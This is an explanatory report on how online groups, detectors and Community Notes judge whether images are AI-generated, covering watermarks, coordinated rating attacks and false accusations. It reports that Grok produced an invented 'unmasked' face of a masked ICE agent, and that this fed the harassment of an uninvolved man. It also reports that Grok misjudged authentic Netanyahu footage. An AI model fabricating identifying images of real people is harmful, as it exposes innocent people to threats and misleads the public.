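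A low false positive rate matters most when AI-generated pictures are rare. If a group checks 1,000 pictures, 50 of them may be AI-generated, and 20 of those may carry a readable watermark. Watermark-reading software with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag those 20 and about one of the 950 pictures that aren't AI-generated. About 95% of its positive results would be right, compared with 16% for the best system in the test on X images.

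A positive watermark result does not prove that the scene is invented or the caption false. Someone may have used an AI editor only to sharpen an authentic photograph. Someone could also try to discredit a real picture by running it through such an editor and then announcing that it has a watermark. An earlier copy without the watermark would help expose this.

#### Why a negative result proves little

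A file may have no watermark because its generator doesn't add one, or didn't when the file was made. Heavy editing or compression can also destroy a watermark. The EBU found that SynthID's software missed a Google-generated image in a photograph of a screen. It also cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's detection tool, which looks for a different watermark, missed some of Meta's AI-generated images after they were cropped. Cropped pictures and screenshots are common in chat groups.

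How much a negative result reveals depends on how many AI-generated pictures carry a readable watermark. Suppose 500 of 1,000 doubtful pictures are AI-generated.

| AI-generated pictures with a readable watermark | Pictures with a negative result | AI-generated share of those |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 800 | 37.5% |
| 95% | 525 | 4.8% |

The numbers are invented, and the table ignores false positives. If 40% of AI-generated pictures carry a detectable watermark, a negative result lowers the probability that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 37.5%. People who intend to deceive can choose a generator without a watermark, so watermarks are probably less common in AI-generated misinformation than in AI-generated pictures in general. OpenAI's verification tool reports no conclusion when it finds no signal, and group members would do well to treat a negative result as inconclusive too.

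New laws should make more AI-generated content traceable. Since 2 August 2026, rules in California and the European Union have required makers of generative AI tools to help the public identify their output. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta and Midjourney, for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the test images from its own company.

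#### Whether platforms show the signals

Group members would have less checking to do if platforms read these signals and labelled the posts themselves. In a late 2025 audit, Indicator posted AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit, which used more than 200 images and videos in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

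Many AI labels were missing because companies store and read the information behind them differently. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, reports that Meta AI put its marker in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google used Content Credentials. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only the Content Credentials. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version of the credentials.

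These audits measured whether platforms displayed a label, so an unlabelled picture may still contain a watermark that the SynthID website can find. The people posting the test files had not tried to remove the signal. The audits did not cover X, Reddit or WhatsApp, where most research on group checking has taken place. Platforms may have improved since March. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), California will phase in further requirements during 2027 and 2028, including some for large online platforms.

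### People and detectors together

If people and detectors make different mistakes, combining them should help. Groh, Epstein and colleagues tested this in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), with about 15,000 participants and the leading deepfake video detector of the time. People and the detector were about equally accurate but erred on different videos. People who saw the detector's prediction were more accurate than either alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate.

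The generators and the detector in that experiment are long out of date, but newer examples also suggest that different methods catch different fakes. Chrysidis and colleagues show a clean AI-generated picture of a pope with a rainbow flag that all three specialised detectors missed. The vision-language models classified it correctly, perhaps because the scene was implausible. For an AI-generated picture of former President Biden in an ordinary-looking scene, the detectors were right and the models were wrong. Four such examples are too few to show how often this happens, and the researchers did not test the two methods together or compare their errors with those of individual people.

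A forum's members mostly judge what they can see, so a detector that measures invisible traces could add new evidence. The possible gain is limited when AI-generated pictures are rare. If 5% of pictures were AI-generated, r/RealOrAI would be right about 11% of the time when it called a picture AI-generated. If GPT-5-mini also classified the picture as AI-generated, and its errors were independent of the forum's, the probability that both were right would rise to only about 32%. The errors are probably not fully independent, since a strange shadow can mislead both a person and a vision-language model.

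Members also have to form their opinions independently of the detector, or their agreement will add little to its score. Five matching screenshots from the same detector count as one test. A group could ask members to judge the picture before anyone shares the detector's result.

A wrong score can be more persuasive than a wrong opinion because it looks like a measurement. Asking an AI assistant carries the same risk. About 9.5% of the notes on AI-generated images in CONVEX name a specific AI system. Across all image notes in CONVEX, Grok accounts for nearly half of such mentions. In the test on X images, a version of Grok wrongly flagged about one in five authentic pictures. The Grok that answers questions on X can also search for sources, so its error rate may be different. Nobody appears to have measured how often a faulty result changes a forum's verdict or a note's rating.

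Anyone who quotes a result should therefore name the tool and link to the file they tested, so others can repeat the check on a better copy. It also helps to say whether the tool found a watermark or only estimated a probability.

Even when every test indicates that an image is AI-generated, someone may still have to check its claim. In October 2026, an X user posted a picture of two blobs labelled "feritle" and "non-feritle" and asked Grok to explain it. Lead Stories reported that Hive rated the image 99.9% likely to be AI-generated and that the SynthID website found Google's watermark. Anyone could also see the misspelling and a Google AI icon in the corner. None of this showed whether the picture's message about fertility was medically accurate, so Lead Stories used an article from the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, to explain what the blobs probably represented.

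## Coordinated rating, false accusations and other group failures

Most errors by detectors and forums are unintentional, but people can also deliberately use Community Notes' rating system to remove corrections they dislike. Indicator found that five X accounts worked together during the 2024 UK general election to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party, its candidates and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister.

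### How five accounts can hide a note

The accounts voted down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts. They also wrote notes arguing that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the campaign. An unusually large share of the corrective notes lost Helpful status and disappeared from public view. It is unclear who ran the accounts.

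The timing and the matching text are good evidence of coordination. It is harder to tell how many notes the group removed, because notes about party politics often divide raters anyway, and some of the group's objections were correct.

A small number of accounts can make a difference because many notes have few ratings. The approximate formula for a note's quality is average support × *k* / (*k* + 9). With a baseline of 0.2, a note with 20 ratings, 90% of them Helpful, scores 0.48. Five Not Helpful ratings would lower its score to 0.38, just under the threshold of 0.40. The same five ratings would lower the score of a note with 200 ratings and 90% approval only from 0.67 to 0.65. This calculation leaves out viewpoint. If the algorithm already places the five accounts on one side, it attributes part of their disapproval to their viewpoint, and the score falls less.

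Similar allegations have come from both sides of politics. The Federalist (2024), a conservative American outlet, cited a user of the Harris campaign's Discord server who said that volunteers should "block" notes the campaign disliked. This message is weaker evidence than Indicator's rating records because it only describes a plan.

### Suppressing and promoting notes on a larger scale

Nobody can see the intentions of real raters, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated raters. Each test had 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes whose true quality the researchers had set. Some raters deliberately voted down good notes that leaned one way.

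When about 20% of the raters did this, almost none of the good notes they targeted became visible, while other notes were hardly affected. If raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could be enough. X's filter against unreliable raters fails once there are enough saboteurs to change which notes succeed, because their ratings then match the outcomes.

Indicator links its findings to this result, but the two differ greatly in scale. X's data for June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, 5% of whom would be nearly 58,000 people. The simulated saboteurs tried to suppress every good note on one side, whereas the five British accounts concentrated on 84 posts. A small group probably can't control the whole system, but it may be able to protect a few politicians throughout a campaign.

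A group could also try to promote a poor note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used simulations on real rating data to test whether coordinated accounts could fake agreement between people with different viewpoints. Some of the researchers work on Community Notes at X. Among notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% over the threshold. None of the notes that had already scored low enough for Not Helpful status could be promoted this way. The simulations covered only the core algorithm, and X has other safeguards, such as software that looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating histories.

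### More resistant scoring

In response, X added a check based on ratings that it requests from contributors, rather than ratings from people who found the note themselves. An organised group can't control whom X asks, even though it can choose which notes to rate. X calculates a second score from the requested ratings alone and withholds Helpful status if the two scores differ too much.

As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the check only stops notes from being shown. It would not keep an accurate note visible after hostile ratings had pushed it below the threshold, which seems to have happened in the UK. X could extend the check by keeping a note visible as long as the contributors X had asked still supported it. This looks like the most promising remedy for suppression, but it would need more ratings, and many notes already have too few.

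Another approach is to give raters unequal influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number per rater, ρ_u, to X's formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

In X's version, ρ_u is effectively 1 for everyone. In the new version, it is higher for people whose ratings, after allowing for leniency and viewpoint, closely follow the estimated quality of notes, and lower for people who vote at random or purely by party. When the new version was run on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the bottom 1% of raters had less than half the normal influence.

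The researchers then simulated 100 groups, each voting down good notes from the other side. The new formula reduced the damage to those notes' scores by 39% when each group had 40 members, but by only 8% when each had ten. The groups of ten were the smallest and the most like the one in the UK. The targeted notes each had at least 200 ratings, so the test does not show how well the formula protects notes with 20.

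Laprevotte's proposed rule includes a safety margin by publishing a note only if it would still qualify after one more hostile rating of the maximum weight. Five hostile accounts would exceed that margin. X could set a larger margin, but fewer notes would then qualify.

None of this research is specific to AI-generated media.

### A real press conference called fake

People can make false accusations without coordinating. The claim that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead and that his six-fingered double was AI-generated persisted after PolitiFact promptly fact-checked it in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference* (Tuquero, 2026).

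Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* that Grok misjudged the footage after fact-checkers had already settled the matter. Grok's reply cited the fingers and its failure to find a matching original from the French broadcaster BFM TV or any mainstream outlet, but a failed search is poor evidence when the original is on another site.

New videos didn't end the argument either. PolitiFact (2026) describes one filmed in a shop, where a terminal displayed a date in 2026, not 2024. In another, from 17 March, Netanyahu walked down a hallway with the American ambassador, held up his hands and said each had five fingers. Someone who believes a government is faking videos of its leader can dismiss any new video it releases. Independent evidence, such as reports from journalists who were in the room, is harder to dismiss.

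### Accusations against artists

Artists face a similar problem when they try to prove they made their own work. The comic artist David Revoy collected dozens of comments from Reddit, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook that called his hand-drawn pictures AI-generated or asked whether they were (*When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, 2026). He had published time-lapse recordings of himself drawing, but the comments continued and became harsher.

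Revoy says that AI companies trained image generators on more than 20 years of his art without his consent. If so, the generators' output may resemble his style, and people who have learned to recognise that style as AI will suspect him of using AI. His collection of accusations shows how persistent they are, but not what share of his readers believe them.

The broadest count of such accusations is in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024). It covers 57 art forums on Reddit up to the end of 2023 and identifies 4,375 posts on which someone other than the poster said or implied that the image was AI-generated. In 87% of these cases, the poster had not said so first. The accused posts and openly labelled AI art together made up less than 0.5% of image posts in 2022 and 2023.

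About a fifth of the accused posts received their first accusation within an hour. Between early and late 2023, the share of accusations with a negative tone rose from 28% to 51% in forums without a rule on AI, and from 39% to 42% in forums that banned it. Matatov and colleagues did not check whether the accusations were true, so their figures don't measure how many were false.

Popular posts were more likely to attract an accusation, which could happen even if viewers were no more suspicious of popular pictures. If one viewer in 10,000 makes an accusation, a picture with 1,000 viewers has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one, and a picture with 50,000 viewers has a 99% chance. A successful artist should therefore expect accusations, and a single accusation is very weak evidence that a picture is AI-generated.

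An accusation does more harm when a moderator acts on it. In an early case, a moderator of r/Art banned an artist who works under the name Ben Moran over a painting that looked AI-generated, according to PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated*. Angry users then flooded the forum, and its moderators complained to Vice that Reddit had not stepped in.

Some Chinese art communities ask accused artists to draw live online while viewers comment on each stroke. Laura Liu, writing in a London School of Economics student newspaper, reports that this has exposed some impostors. But drawing live is stressful, and the result may not resemble the artist's other work. It would be fairer for the accuser to give moderators a specific reason privately, and for the artist to show them sketches or layered files. None of the studies covered here tested this procedure,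 and Revoy's experience suggests that even good evidence won't convince everyone.

### Real political images taken for AI

*Disconnected from reality* (Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright, 2024) examined 300 randomly chosen posts from X, YouTube and Reddit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. All the posts discussed the 2024 US election and mentioned AI. Users who judged whether content was authentic were wrong 52% of the time, and they mistook real content for AI-generated content more often than the reverse.

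The sample probably exaggerates this imbalance. Someone who believes an AI-generated picture is real has little reason to mention AI, so the study would miss many mistakes of that kind. The study also inconsistently reports the share of wrong judgements that involved detection tools or amateur investigation, giving 13% in one place and 58% in another, so it is unclear how often faulty methods were to blame.

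Detection tools can give false accusations more weight. In a post that received five million views, an X user claimed that a detector had rated a phone call between Joe Biden and Kamala Harris 98% likely to be AI-generated. The company behind the detector said the user had tested a different clip. Accurately reported results can also be wrong. IDMO's *Major AI image detection tools deceive online users* reports that three of five tools in a NewsGuard audit frequently flagged real images as AI-generated. The other two, Hive and Sightengine, did not misidentify any.

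For news pictures, the best protection against false accusations is to treat an odd detail or a detector score as a reason to look for the original recording, and to wait for other evidence before making an accusation.

### The liar's dividend

A politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is AI-generated. If people believe this, or at least become unsure, the politician gains what is called the liar's dividend. Such a denial can achieve more when people expect to see more AI-generated media.

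Suppose a politician always denies fake recordings and also denies half of the genuine ones. If viewers start out thinking that 5% of recordings of the politician are fake, a denial should raise their estimate to about 10%. If they start at 40%, a denial should raise it to 57%, so they would think the recording was probably fake. (The percentages are invented.) Ordinary users' false accusations may therefore help a politician who has never made any, by raising suspicion before the recording appears.

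Jacobs and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Among posts that discussed AI in the election without mentioning a particular item, about 45% accused a candidate, party or group of voters of using AI systematically to deceive. Anyone who believes this has a ready excuse to ignore authentic evidence from that side. But the study did not measure whether any politician benefited. An experiment could test this by showing people a genuine, damaging recording of a politician, also showing half of them a denial, and comparing what the two groups think of the politician.

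This suspicion can also hurt people who are telling the truth. Netanyahu had to keep proving that he was alive because of doubts about his press conference.

### The wrong man in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. Users on X asked Grok to "unmask" him, and it apparently produced a picture of a bare-faced man at the scene, according to NPR (2026).

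By that night, the picture was circulating with the name Steve Grove. By the next morning, people were turning their anger on at least two men with that name who had no connection to the shooting (NPR, *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026). One was the chief executive of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Another, Steven Grove, owned a gun shop in Missouri and told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota. PolitiFact's *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) rated the claim about the agent "Pants on Fire".

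Misbar (2026) reports that the shop owner woke on 8 January to find his personal and business Facebook pages full of accusations. He also received threats, and Meta shut down his account. Lead Stories' *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (2026) reports that a post in a Facebook group told members to contact the local prosecutor and demand that he or she prosecute "Steve Grove".

Lead Stories could not establish how the name became attached to the picture. Gizmodo suggests that it came from the newspaper executive, so it is unclear whether anyone matched the AI-generated face to a real man. The picture may only have made a baseless name more convincing by giving people a face for it.

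No one could have identified the agent from the picture in any case. A video of a masked man does not show his mouth or chin, so an image generator invents plausible ones. If the visible part of his face fit one man in 10,000, it would fit about 13,000 of the roughly 130 million men in the United States, and an invented chin would not narrow the search. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, told NPR that enhancement can produce a clear picture that is useless for identifying anyone.

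Enhancement can damage other evidence too. Later that month, people shared a sharpened still from a genuine video of the shooting of Alex Pretti, also in Minneapolis. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that the software had removed an agent's head and blended a leg into a gun on the ground. Anyone using the image to work out who was holding what could easily have been misled.

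### Why the usual checks came too late

PolitiFact published its fact-check on 8 January, the day after the shooting. That is fast for professional work, but people in the Minneapolis case had acted on the first name they saw, and the shop owner had already woken up to the accusations. On r/RealOrAI, members discuss a picture for 12 hours, and a wrong verdict usually harms nobody in the meantime.

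Nobody could settle the matter by finding an older copy either, because no real picture of the unmasked agent at the scene existed. The closest thing to an original was the video. The Associated Press pointed out in a fact-check, carried in Fox 21's *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online*, that the footage never shows the officer without a mask. Any user could have checked this in minutes by watching the video.

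Shared anger probably discouraged people from checking the name. When many people are demanding justice for a killing, someone who questions the name may seem to be defending the killer, and each repetition of the name looks like independent confirmation. This explanation fits the speed of events, but none of the reports on the case measured users' emotions or how many users had doubts.

There is also no good estimate of how often online crowds name the wrong person, since news organisations mostly cover the cases that cause serious harm. The simplest remedy is for moderators to remove any private individual's name until officials or a news organisation confirm it, and to reject AI-enhanced pictures as evidence of identity. This would sometimes delay a correct identification, but members who believe they know the name could still send it to investigators privately.

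### What better generators will change

False accusations are likely to increase as generators improve. When AI-generated and real pictures look alike, people can learn less from a picture's appearance about where it came from, and they suspect both kinds. Over a year, members of r/RealOrAI wrongly flagged more real items without getting better at telling the two apart. Old clues also become misleading. If generators once drew a sixth finger in 5% of their pictures and real photographs seem to show one in 0.1%, an extra finger is strong evidence of AI. Once generators also do so in only 0.1%, an extra finger is no longer evidence of AI, but people may keep relying on it for years.

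Better generators will also make invented faces more convincing without making them more accurate. But the rush to name a culprit comes from the group, and a false name can spread without any picture.

Coordinated rating depends even less on picture quality. The British accounts needed only votes and some copied text, and members of Indian chat groups were leaving politically convenient falsehoods uncorrected before image generators were in common use. AI could still make coordination easier by running large numbers of accounts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns of this in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026. It advises Meta to wait until data show that its safeguards work before introducing notes in countries with a history of large disinformation networks.
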